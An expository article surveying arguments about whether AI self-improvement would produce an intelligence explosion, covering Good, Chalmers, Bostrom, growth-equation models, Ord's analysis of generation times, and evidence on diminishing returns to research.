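# Limits on an AI intelligence explosion from diminishing returns, system collapse and hard bounds

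## The argument for an intelligence explosion and the kinds of limit it could meet

An intelligence explosion is a sustained, accelerating rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI systems that improve AI systems. One machine designs a better machine, which is in turn a better designer, and the process repeats until machines far exceed human ability. The idea goes back to the 1960s. Many of its critics have denied that machines will ever match people. Others accept that they will but doubt that an explosion would follow. Each gain might make the next one harder to get, systems might break down once they grow complex enough, or mathematics or physics might set a limit that no design can pass.

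Writers often use interchangeably three terms that *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes. Recursive self-improvement is the mechanism, an intelligence explosion is the process it may drive, and a "singularity" is the supposed end state. The mechanism can operate without causing an explosion. AI already does part of the research that produces its successors. Anthropic announced in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code, as Salvaggio (2026) recounts in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The evaluation group METR later estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI help with coding.

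The definition of an intelligence explosion in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) requires the growth rate itself to keep rising as the technology improves. This excludes both a burst that fades and a jump to a higher but steady rate. Human population shows why the rise has to be sustained. It grew so fast in the twentieth century that one famous model projected an infinite population by 2026 (Thorstad 2024, *Against the singularity hypothesis*), but forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

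### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

The statistician I. J. Good made the original argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated to 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

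"Unquestionably" is stronger than the definition supports. The definition guarantees that the machine is better at design than people, but it doesn't establish how far the machine's successor will surpass it, or whether the successor after that will be a worthwhile improvement.

The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that a critic would have to say which step fails. In outline, Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, has three premises:

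1. There will be AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, or superintelligence: a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

It follows that there will be AI++. Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, and adds the proviso "absent defeaters", which covers catastrophes, resource shortages and a decision not to build such systems. Chalmers supports the first premise by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and that people may one day emulate a brain closely enough to reproduce its behavior. He supports the second by arguing that engineers can usually extend whatever method produced a piece of software.

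The third premise uses Good's reasoning, which Chalmers sets out as a chain of machines. Let AI₁ be the first machine more intelligent than both people and its own maker, and let δ be the margin by which it beats that maker. If each machine in the chain can build a successor that is better by at least δ, then enough steps will reach AI++. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases can approach a limit without passing it. Chalmers replies in *The Singularity: A Reply* that the definitions hold δ fixed, so the steps cannot shrink below it. This is logically correct, but the argument still needs a reason to think that each machine can build a successor that much better.

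The argument relies on the proportionality thesis, the claim that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this the argument's "most crucial assumption". Without it, successive gains could shrink so quickly that intelligence levels off. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. In an example Chalmers gives, the first gain is instead 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is still more intelligent than its maker, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level.

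In the same reply, Chalmers repeats a parody of Good's argument that a teacher in a Berkeley audience suggested. It defines a superteacher as one who surpasses every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects that, probably because a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and because pupils' brains have limited capacity. A defender of Good's argument has to show that machine design differs from teaching.

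Chalmers argues that it could be enough for the thesis to hold for a hundred or so steps within one class of designs. It need not hold for every possible system or go on forever. Whether it holds does depend on the scale of measurement, because almost any measure of intelligence on which the argument works can be rescaled, perhaps logarithmically, so that the argument fails. Chalmers therefore asks for a measure that fits ordinary judgments of who is more intelligent than whom.

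The direct evidence for the thesis is thin. Chalmers observes that a fairly small difference in design ability, between Turing and an average person, made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single data point from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. The argument also substitutes design ability for intelligence, though some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and much worse at designing computers. Both objections seem correct. They undermine this evidence for the thesis but do not show that the thesis is false, and Thorstad says that such doubts do not make an explosion physically impossible.

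Chalmers also listed three "structural obstacles" that could make the thesis, and with it the explosion, fail. There may be limits in intelligence space, with people already near the top of what is possible. Takeoff may fail because people cannot build the machine that would start the process, even though higher levels exist. Returns may also diminish, as in the shrinking series above, and Chalmers rated this as perhaps the most serious of the three. Two other kinds of obstacle would leave the self-improvement loop intact. Improving the ability that drives the loop might not improve the abilities people care about, or people and machines might choose not to use that ability. Chalmers thought a failure of motivation was the most likely thing to prevent an explosion.

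### Optimization power and recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, put the same dispute into one line:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit from its current level. *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, notes that the formula is true by definition. It therefore predicts nothing without assumptions about how the two quantities behave.

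Bostrom expected optimization power to rise steeply after a point called crossover, beyond which the system's improvement comes mostly from the system itself. An example in the reading-group notes illustrates how far an ordinary company is from that point. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its time. Its next improvement then arrives about 1.0005 times as fast, which is a very weak feedback loop.

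Bostrom thought recalcitrance could stay low or even drop, since a project might buy far more hardware or find one missing insight when everything else was ready. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, shows that if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth that would have been exponential becomes linear. Benthall's claim that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance is unfair, because *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's defense of Bostrom's book, cites the page on which he says that recalcitrance would not stay constant as a system neared the physical limits of information processing, "if not sooner".

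In these terms, the proportionality thesis is that a more intelligent machine's greater ability to design improvements will outweigh the greater difficulty of improving it, by enough to keep each gain in intelligence proportional to the level already reached.

### Four kinds of limit

A critic who says that the process "must hit a limit" could mean at least four kinds of limit. A population of bacteria in a dish can meet all of them.

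A bacterial population with a fixed supply of food multiplies until it reaches a ceiling and levels off. There can also be a cap on speed, because a cell needs some minimum time to copy itself however rich the food. The population cannot double faster than that, though it may go on doubling for as long as the food lasts. *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions* describes experiments that show two other cases, a self-sustaining threshold and collapse. *Corynebacterium ammoniagenes* has a self-sustaining threshold because it makes its surroundings more alkaline and also does better in alkaline surroundings. Enough cells together can create the conditions they need, while a population that starts too sparse dies out. *Pseudomonas veronii* can collapse because it also makes its surroundings more alkaline but does better in acidic ones. It can grow until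 its surroundings are too alkaline for it to survive, and then go extinct.

The experimenters also added a buffer, a chemical that reduces changes in acidity. It saved *P. veronii* but raised the starting density that *C. ammoniagenes* needed to survive. So the kind of limit matters in practice, because a remedy for one can make another worse.

In AI, a ceiling would be a level of capability that the process could approach or reach but not pass. In Bostrom's formula, recalcitrance becomes infinite there. A cap on speed would come from the generation time, which is the time one full round of improvement takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls it very unlikely that this time can shrink toward zero. It describes an explosion in which growth accelerates while the rounds are getting shorter, continues at a steady exponential rate once they can get no shorter, and levels off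 only if capability nears a ceiling. A speed cap by itself therefore affects when machines reach a given level of capability, not whether they can reach it.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates the threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of k new neutrons. While k was below 1, the neutron count rose and then leveled off each time the team drew the control rod out a little. Drawing it out another twelve inches brought k to 1.0006, and the count doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the reactor down. Yudkowsky doesn't offer the reactor as evidence about AI, but it shows that a loop below the threshold can still produce some growth. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that present-day AI is below the threshold. Naam estimates that the self-improvement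 loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, but still expects extremely rapid progress.

System collapse would be a loss of working capability caused by a system's own size, complexity or accumulated errors. Bostrom's formula cannot represent it, because the formula gives the rate of growth in intelligence as one positive quantity divided by another, so growth can slow but intelligence cannot fall. The claim that a system will collapse is therefore different from the claim that its returns will diminish, and needs different evidence.

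Diminishing returns are not among the four because they are a cause and not an outcome. They may produce a ceiling, keep the loop below its threshold, or only slow the climb, depending on how steeply the returns fall.

### What a gain costs and what it is worth

"Returns" also has two meanings in this debate. Returns to improving intelligence concern how hard the next gain is to get, which bears on whether a machine's self-improvement will accelerate. Returns on having intelligence concern how much a gain lets the machine, or anyone else who has it, accomplish in the world. MIRI separates the two in its reply to the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that a large gain in intelligence would necessarily bring a large gain in power.

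Either kind of return can be high while the other is low. If improvement stalled with machines no better than good human scientists but a million times faster, they would, by MIRI's estimate, do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour. The world would still change enormously, except where the work had to wait for something slow, such as building a particle accelerator. Yudkowsky sketches the reverse case, in which people can build machines as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but the easy discoveries are gone and millions of such machines achieve only a little more than one would. The two kinds of return overlap in AI research, which is itself one of the uses of intelligence.

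### Does it exist, where is it, and does it bind in time?

Some limits are hard bounds that no design or effort could pass, while others are practical obstacles that better methods might remove. Benthall's account of prediction contains one of each. No system can improve on the accuracy of a perfect calculation. Hardware also limits how fast a system can compute, but the system can acquire better hardware.

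Arguments for limits can be a priori or empirical. An a priori argument relies on logic, mathematics or very general principles, without measurements of AI systems. It can establish that a hard bound exists, but often not how far away it is. An empirical argument starts from measurements, such as how much effort each recent improvement took. It is better than an a priori argument at showing where obstacles lie, but much worse at showing that nobody will find a way around them.

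We therefore need to ask of every proposed limit whether it exists, where it is, and whether it binds before AI far exceeds people. Showing that a limit exists does not show that it binds that early, but the two are easily confused. Chalmers's exchange with the logician Selmer Bringsjord illustrates the difference. Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that an ordinary computing machine can never create a machine of a higher computational class, and concluded that AI++ is out of reach. Chalmers replied that if human minds are themselves ordinary computing machines, then mice, apes, average people and Einstein are all on the same side of any such boundary, and nothing in the argument suggests that Einstein is near it.

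## When diminishing returns stop growth and when they only slow it

Gains that shrink at every step can add up to very little or eventually carry a system past any finite level, depending on how fast they shrink. How soon either happens depends on how long each step takes. Critics of the intelligence explosion often argue that machine intelligence will level off because improvements to AI will keep getting smaller, but shrinking gains alone don't imply this.

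### Adding up shrinking gains

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Toby Walsh (2016), an AI researcher, argues that a system might improve itself infinitely many times and still gain only a limited amount of intelligence, because AI systems have usually improved quickly at first and then become very hard to improve. If each gain is half the one before, the system never gets beyond twice its starting intelligence. Walsh expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years but no runaway growth.

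The ceiling is twice the starting level only when the first gain is half the starting level. If each gain is half the one before, the gains add up to twice the first. A system that starts at 1 and first gains 1/2 goes to 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, never reaching 2. If the first gain is 1, the ceiling is 3. A system with an enormous first gain would still level off, but at a very high point. The shrinking series from Chalmers levels off about 21% above its start because its first gain is only 10%. The total is slightly more than twice the first gain because percentages compound.

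Roman Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies to Walsh with the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. Each term is smaller than the last, but the sum has no bound because the terms form endless groups that each add more than 1/2: 1/3 and 1/4, then the next four terms, then the next eight, and so on.

The sum grows extremely slowly, though. It takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20. If a machine improved itself this way once a year, it would have no ceiling, but its growth would be too slow for anyone to notice that. The series shows only that shrinking gains do not have to lead to a ceiling. It does not support Yampolskiy's further claim that it is "just as possible" that returns to self-improvement will not diminish at all.

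Past gains may not show whether a system's total gain will grow without limit or stay below some ceiling. If the nth gain is 1/n, the total grows without limit, but if it is 1/n^1.01, the total never passes 101. The tenth gain is 0.1 in the first case and about 0.098 in the second, a difference that no measurement of AI progress could detect.

In a 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten describes a case in which intelligence grows without a ceiling but does not explode. The ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while their hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. Felten finds it plausible that designing machines is similar, so that exponential improvement in a designer's intelligence brings only linear improvement in its designs. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its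 own logarithm, then after a long time T it is roughly proportional to T log T. Between T = 1,000 and T = 2,000, it would multiply by about 2.2, compared with 2 under linear growth.

The chess evidence is weaker than it looks because the usual chess rating, Elo, is logarithmic. A lead of 100 Elo points gives a player odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the same progress in chess is linear in Elo but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence. Chess supports Felten's conclusion only if ability at machine design behaves more like an Elo rating than like the odds.

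### The standard growth equation

Most recent models of self-improvement use continuous growth instead of a list of gains. The usual equation, which comes from economics, is:

dA/dt = k × A^r

Here A is the system's capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a constant. The exponent r determines how much a more capable system speeds up its own improvement. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed. If r is 1/2, doubling A raises the speed by only about 41%. If r is 0, the speed stays the same as capability rises, and if r is negative, the speed falls.

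Small differences in r produce very different outcomes. The table starts every system at A = 1 with k = 1.

| r | Type of growth | A at time 5 | A at time 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Slower than linear | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| 0 | Linear | 6 | 11 |
| 1/2 | Quadratic | 12 | 36 |
| 1 | Exponential | 148 | 22,026 |
| 1.1 | Hyperbolic | 1,024 | Infinite |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | Infinite since time 1 | Infinite since time 1 |

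When r is between 0 and 1, growth accelerates in absolute terms but its percentage rate keeps falling. When r is exactly 1, the percentage rate is constant, but that rate can be low. Felten points out that a savings account paying 1% interest grows exponentially and never produces a "wealth explosion".

Any r above 1 gives singular growth, meaning that A becomes infinite at a finite date in the model. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved the equation for exponents just above 1. With an exponent of 1.1, A becomes infinite at time 10, and with 1.001, at time 1,000. The date moves later as r falls toward 1, and there is no such date once r reaches 1.

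### Where the exponent comes from

The economist Charles Jones published a model in 1995 that many researchers now use to think about r. In Ord's notation it is:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

In this equation, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each of them is. λ and β represent different kinds of diminishing returns. λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1/2, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 41%, because some of them do the same work or spend time coordinating. β is greater than 0 and represents ideas becoming harder to find. Walsh quotes Microsoft cofounder Paul Allen on a similar effect that Allen called the "complexity brake": the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need to go further.

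With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is less than 1, so technology improves forever but more slowly than exponentially. Jones suggested that technology had grown exponentially because exponential population growth kept adding researchers.

AI could supply researchers in a different way. Tom Davidson and colleagues, in a 2026 working paper that Ord discusses, consider AI systems that can do research as well as people, and let A stand for how efficiently those systems use computing power. If C is the amount of computing power, the effective number of researchers is C × A, since doubling the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many of them. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

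dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1 − β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays fixed, then δ × C^λ is a constant, and this is the standard equation with:

r = 1 + λ − β

Growth is therefore singular if λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.3, r is 1.2 and the model goes to infinity. If β is 0.7 instead, r is 0.8 and the percentage growth rate keeps falling. In both cases, researchers duplicate each other's work and ideas become harder to find. Showing that both kinds of diminishing returns exist is therefore not enough to show that growth will slow down. That depends on whether λ or β is larger, which is an empirical question.

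The result can be even more explosive if the systems' owners reinvest. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Anders Sandberg, 2009) describes a model in which research uses both capital and existing knowledge, and the economy saves part of its output to build more capital. Growth can be singular with a constant population if the exponents on knowledge and capital add up to more than 1. An explosion is therefore possible even if each has diminishing returns by itself, for example with an exponent of 0.6.

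In Davidson and colleagues' model, the amount of research labor grows, but none of the simulated researchers becomes more intelligent than the first ones. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since systems that can make themselves more numerous could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, had already found that weakening a feedback loop may not be enough to control it. The paper models the world's knowledge, W, and the speed of its computers, V. At first people do all the research, so W rises at a constant rate, and each unit added to W multiplies V by the same factor. Computer speed then grows exponentially, as it has under Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If computers do the research instead, W rises at a rate proportional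 to V, and both become infinite in a finite time.

Moravec thought it "surely too optimistic" to assume that every new piece of knowledge would multiply computer speed by the same factor, because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete. But in his model, growth still reached infinity in a finite time even if computer speed rose only as the square of knowledge. This could happen if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge. If speed was only proportional to knowledge, growth was exponential.

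### How the choice of equation decides whether there is a ceiling

None of the systems in the table has a ceiling, and no other value of r would create one. The speed of progress, k × A^r, is greater than zero at every positive level of A. Between the start and any higher finite level, the speed therefore has a minimum that is also greater than zero, so the system must eventually reach that level. Even with r = −999, A grows without limit, although a system that starts at A = 1 with k = 1 would need about 10^298 units of time to double once.

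Anyone who models self-improvement with a power law has therefore ruled out a ceiling before looking at any data. Ord acknowledges this in a footnote, calling it a byproduct of the equation's simple form. Within this model, an estimate that r is below 1 can show that progress will slow down, but not that it will stop.

The logistic equation has the opposite bias, because it includes a ceiling from the start:

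dA/dt = k × A × (1 − A/K)

While A is small, this is almost the same as exponential growth. As A approaches K, the term in parentheses approaches zero and growth stops. Sandberg suggests that knowledge might grow like this if there are only a finite number of useful facts to discover about nature, because the remaining ones may become harder to find as they run out. K cannot be estimated from early data, because when A is a thousandth of K, growth is only 0.1% slower than it would be with no ceiling.

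Walsh's halving series also has a built-in ceiling. It starts at 1 and can never pass 2, because each gain is exactly half the remaining distance. Yampolskiy's series behaves roughly like the equation dA/dt = e^(−A), in which each additional unit of capability A makes progress about 2.7 times slower. At high A, the growth rate falls more steeply than under any power law, but growth never stops.

Sandberg describes economists who chose an equation to exclude explosive growth. They required that knowledge never become infinite in finite time, and that it shrink toward zero only in the infinite past. With the standard equation, r above 1 breaks the first rule and r below 1 breaks the second, so only exponential growth is left. Sandberg objects that a simplified model need not hold for all time, and this seems right. A model that predicts infinity will fail at some point, but it can still be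 accurate before then. Ord adds that a hyperbola might fit AI progress for only a short period and still cover many orders of magnitude of capability, because so much of the growth happens in that period.

Diminishing returns put a ceiling on growth when upkeep rises in proportion to size. In an equation for the growth of cities that Sandberg reproduces, a city uses part of its output to maintain what it has already built and the rest to grow. Suppose its output is twice the square root of its size, and its upkeep equals its size. At size 1, output is 2 and upkeep is 1, so the city grows. At size 4, both are 4, so nothing is left for growth.

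The height of the ceiling depends on how steeply returns fall. If output were twice the size to the power 0.9 instead of 0.5, the same city would keep growing until it reached size 1,024. If the exponent were more than 1, output would stay above upkeep and there would be no ceiling. So an argument that AI will level off needs, besides diminishing returns, something like upkeep or a finite supply of things to discover, and some reason to think that this limit starts to matter early. Ord mentions the possibility that a system might strain under its own growing size or complexity.

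### Growth between exponential and infinite

In the standard equation, all growth faster than exponential is singular. Ord shows that this too is a result of using a power law. Replace k × A^r with any function f(A), so that f(A) is the speed of progress at each level of capability. A small climb of height dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and the time for the whole climb is the sum of these small times:

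t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level to infinity

If f(A) is always greater than zero and this total is finite, A becomes infinite at that date. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the total is 1, which is why the last system in the table became infinite at time 1. If f(A) = A, the total is infinite and A grows exponentially.

Some functions grow faster than A but not fast enough to meet the condition. If f(A) = A × log(A), a system that starts at 2 reaches about 7 at time 1, 168 at time 2, 1.1 million at time 3 and 27 quadrillion at time 4, but it does not become infinite at any finite time. Such growth could occur if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to log(A), because they learn a little from one another's work. Ray Kurzweil, who popularized the singularity, preferred this form because it avoids infinite knowledge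 in a finite world. Moravec found that squaring the logarithm is enough to make the system become infinite in finite time again.

The distinction affects how people should read data about AI progress. Suppose some measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. In a power-law model, that pattern would imply that capability becomes infinite in finite time. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, capability would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is faster than any exponential but always finite. Measurements over a limited range can't settle whether capability would become infinite in finite time, because that depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity. Ord treats an r above 1 over some measured range as limited evidence for an explosion, and an r below 1 as limited evidence against one.

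The choice of scale affects whether growth is exponential more than whether it is singular, meaning that it reaches infinity in a finite time. Taking logarithms turns exponential growth into linear growth, as happens with Elo ratings. But if a quantity goes to infinity at some date, its logarithm does too. The exception is a scale with a maximum. When a system's average time between failures becomes infinite, its reliability has only reached 100%. METR's time horizon, which measures how long a person would need for the tasks an AI system can complete, has a similar problem. Ord warns that it could go to infinity while a system still lacked some important ability, such as creativity.

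### The time that each round takes

These equations all treat improvement as continuous, but AI developers improve their systems in rounds. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) starts with separate updates and derives its continuous equation by letting the time between them shrink to zero. This approximation works well enough for many feedback loops, such as a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker from 30 meters away, where the volume goes up in steps of about a tenth of a second. But a round of AI improvement may take months or years, because developers have to build and train a better system before it can help with the next one.

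Singular growth is impossible with rounds of fixed length, because only a finite number of rounds can take place before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Suppose A starts at 1 and each round adds A² to it. A then grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over five rounds, but it never becomes infinite. Under the continuous version of the same rule, A becomes infinite at time 1. If each round takes one unit of time, growth in rounds has only brought A to 2 by then.

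The rounds themselves may get shorter as AI speeds up the work. Let Tₙ be the generation time of round n, and let ΔAₙ be the gain in that round. Ord proves that A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if both of these are true:

1. The sum of all the generation times, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ and so on, is finite.
2. The sum of all the gains, ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ and so on, is infinite.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, and a finite number of rounds cannot take A to infinity. If the gains add up to a finite amount, A has a ceiling no matter how many rounds there are. If the generation times add up to a finite amount and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many rounds finish by a finite date and carry A past every finite level.

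Exceeding one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for missing the other. Suppose the first round takes one year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, and every round multiplies A by 2^A. The gains are enormous, but the times form the harmonic series, whose sum is infinite, so A never becomes infinite in a finite time. Now suppose round n takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds 1/n to A. These are the same shrinking gains as in Yampolskiy's series, yet A becomes infinite after about 101 years.

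The second example also shows that singular growth requires the length of each round to shrink toward zero. By the time the system passes 10, after about nine and a half years, each round takes only 39 minutes, and later rounds would have to be shorter still.

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, proposed an early model in which AI shortens the rounds. In the simplified version that Ord and Chalmers both use, researchers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. Once the researchers are AI systems running on those computers, each doubling also doubles the speed at which they work. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, and the one after that takes six months:

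2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years

Computers would be infinitely fast after four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion. This could happen without any gain in intelligence, though he also considers a combined version in which each new machine is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast.

In Solomonoff's own model, which also includes spending, the cost of computing halves every four years at first, then faster as AI systems join the research community. If a year's spending could initially buy computing capacity equal to that of all human computer scientists, the research community in the model becomes infinitely large after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth 21.51 years. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but predicted that the research community would still grow at least a hundredfold within about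 11 years.

If each round has a minimum length, computers never become infinitely fast. Suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because factories need that long to make new chips. The first four doublings take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years, as before, so computers are 16 times as fast after 3.75 years. The next doubling would have taken six weeks without the minimum, but it takes three months, and so does every doubling after it. Speed then multiplies by 16 every year, and by the end of the tenth year computers are more than 500 million times as fast as they were at the start.

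Ord compares several kinds of round. Developing a successor to the machines that now print the most advanced chips takes decades. Designing a better method for a model's main training run takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software that surrounds it, such as its prompts and tools, in seconds, but Ord expects improvements from that source to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. AI might shorten many of these rounds considerably, but Ord thinks each probably has some minimum time.

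Once the rounds reach their minimum length, growth becomes linear if each round adds the same amount, or exponential if each adds the same percentage, as in the example with the three-month limit. Ord finds exponential growth quite plausible. In that case, growth accelerates while the rounds get shorter, then continues at a steady exponential rate much higher than when people did the research, and finally levels off near a ceiling. The acceleration fades gradually as the rounds approach their minimum length.

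In the three-month example, these phases could follow one another quickly. If there were a ceiling at a million times the starting speed, growth of 16 times a year would bring computers close to it in less than eight years. Only the last phase involves a ceiling, and diminishing returns need not cause it.

Ord doesn't predict any of this with confidence. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), recorded in July, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion. But AI research could become dangerously fast without singular growth, and even without a change in the shape of the curve. If AI only made research ten times as fast, every year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate, and society would have a tenth of the time to respond to it.

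## Whether returns to AI research are in fact diminishing

The same results can show shrinking or growing gains, depending on the measure. Suppose three generations of an AI system make one mistake in every 10 tasks, then one in 100, then one in 1,000. Their success rates are 90%, 99% and 99.9%, so the second improvement is a tenth the size of the first. But the number of tasks per mistake rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000, so by that measure the second improvement is ten times the size of the first. A claim that AI research has diminishing returns therefore means little without a stated measure of results and, usually, one of effort.

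### Scales that make gains look small or large

Thorstad argues that intelligence grows sublinearly with computing power, so doubling the computing power less than doubles the intelligence. The evidence comes from Neil Thompson and colleagues, who studied chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting. In each field, performance grew roughly linearly while computing power grew exponentially. If intelligence in general behaves like this, a machine that kept doubling its hardware at regular intervals would gain intelligence only at a steady rate.

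The scale problem affects all four fields. Go ratings are usually logarithmic, like Elo ratings in chess, so a straight line can represent exponential progress. Weather forecasts and protein structure predictions are scored on accuracy, which has a maximum, so gains must eventually shrink however fast the underlying methods improve.

Thorstad's claim also implies less than it seems to, even if the scale is right. Let intelligence I be the logarithm of computing power C, and suppose that the percentage growth rate of computing power is proportional to the intelligence of whoever designs it. Then:

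dC/dt = C × log(C), and so dI/dt = I

In this case, intelligence grows exponentially even though it is only the logarithm of computing power. To get linear growth, Thorstad must also assume either that more intelligent designers don't make hardware improve faster or that something else, such as a shortage of new ideas, cancels out their help. The data on chess and weather can't support either assumption, because they measure how well a program does its task, not how fast anyone improves the hardware.

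The choice of scale affects whether growth is singular much less than it affects whether growth accelerates. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls two measures similar if each grows without bound whenever the other does, so growth is singular on both or neither. A capability that rises as t^10 on one scale rises as 10 × log(t) on a logarithmic version of that scale. Its growth accelerates on the first scale and slows down on the second, but it isn't singular on either.

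METR's time horizon is not similar to intelligence in this sense. An infinite horizon would establish only perfect reliability at routine professional computer work, and someone might still build another system that solved much harder problems with much less computing power. METR's current tasks take humans at most 16 hours, so they can't measure longer horizons. Ord compares an infinite horizon with Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, in which a quantity became infinite at the hole's edge. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came only from the choice of coordinates.

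Computing power may have the same problem when used as a measure. Much recent progress has come from training systems on problems whose answers a program can check, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that performance may level off where no such check exists. If so, even unlimited computing power might leave a system worse than people at some kinds of work.

Economists can give "diminishing" a definite meaning by measuring the efficiency of AI software instead of its intelligence. They can then ask whether each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the one before, and whether the extra labor from that doubling is enough to produce the next.

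### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The first fish are easy to catch, and the rest are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 drugs that American regulators approved. In the 2000s it produced less than one. Developed countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

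The closest example to AI is the computer chip. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Chipmakers kept up with Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, only by putting far more labor and capital into each doubling. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same decline, because it comes from the problems, not the people working on them. Even a small decline would become large over many rounds of self-improvement.

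Thorstad is probably right that AI researchers would not escape the decline. Whether it would stop them depends on what the extra effort bought. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about 3 million. In Jones's equation, the percentage growth rate of technology is proportional to L^λ × A^(−β), where L is research effort and A is the level of technology. The rate stayed roughly constant while L rose 18-fold and A rose 3-million-fold, so:

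18^λ = 3,000,000^β, which gives β ≈ 0.19 × λ

Growth is singular when λ is greater than β, and here λ is about five times β. If λ is 1, the exponent r is about 1.8. So if better chips had supplied the labor for chip research, chip technology in this model would have gone to infinity despite the eighteenfold fall in productivity.

The calculation favors an intelligence explosion because it treats each doubling of transistors as a doubling of the research force and ignores the factories that each new generation of chips needed. Even so, the eighteenfold fall in research productivity is small compared with the 3-million-fold rise in transistors. The examples from medicine and farming have no such feedback loop, because better drugs do not add to the workforce that looks for new ones.

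Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make the same comparison for AI software in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. They compare the recent rate of software progress with the growth in the number of human researchers who produced it. If progress has been steady, the ratio of the two growth rates equals λ/β. Suppose that software efficiency doubled every year while the number of researchers grew by 50% a year. Then λ would be about 1.7 times β, and software research could sustain an explosion. If the number of researchers had also doubled every year, λ would equal β, exactly the borderline for an explosion.

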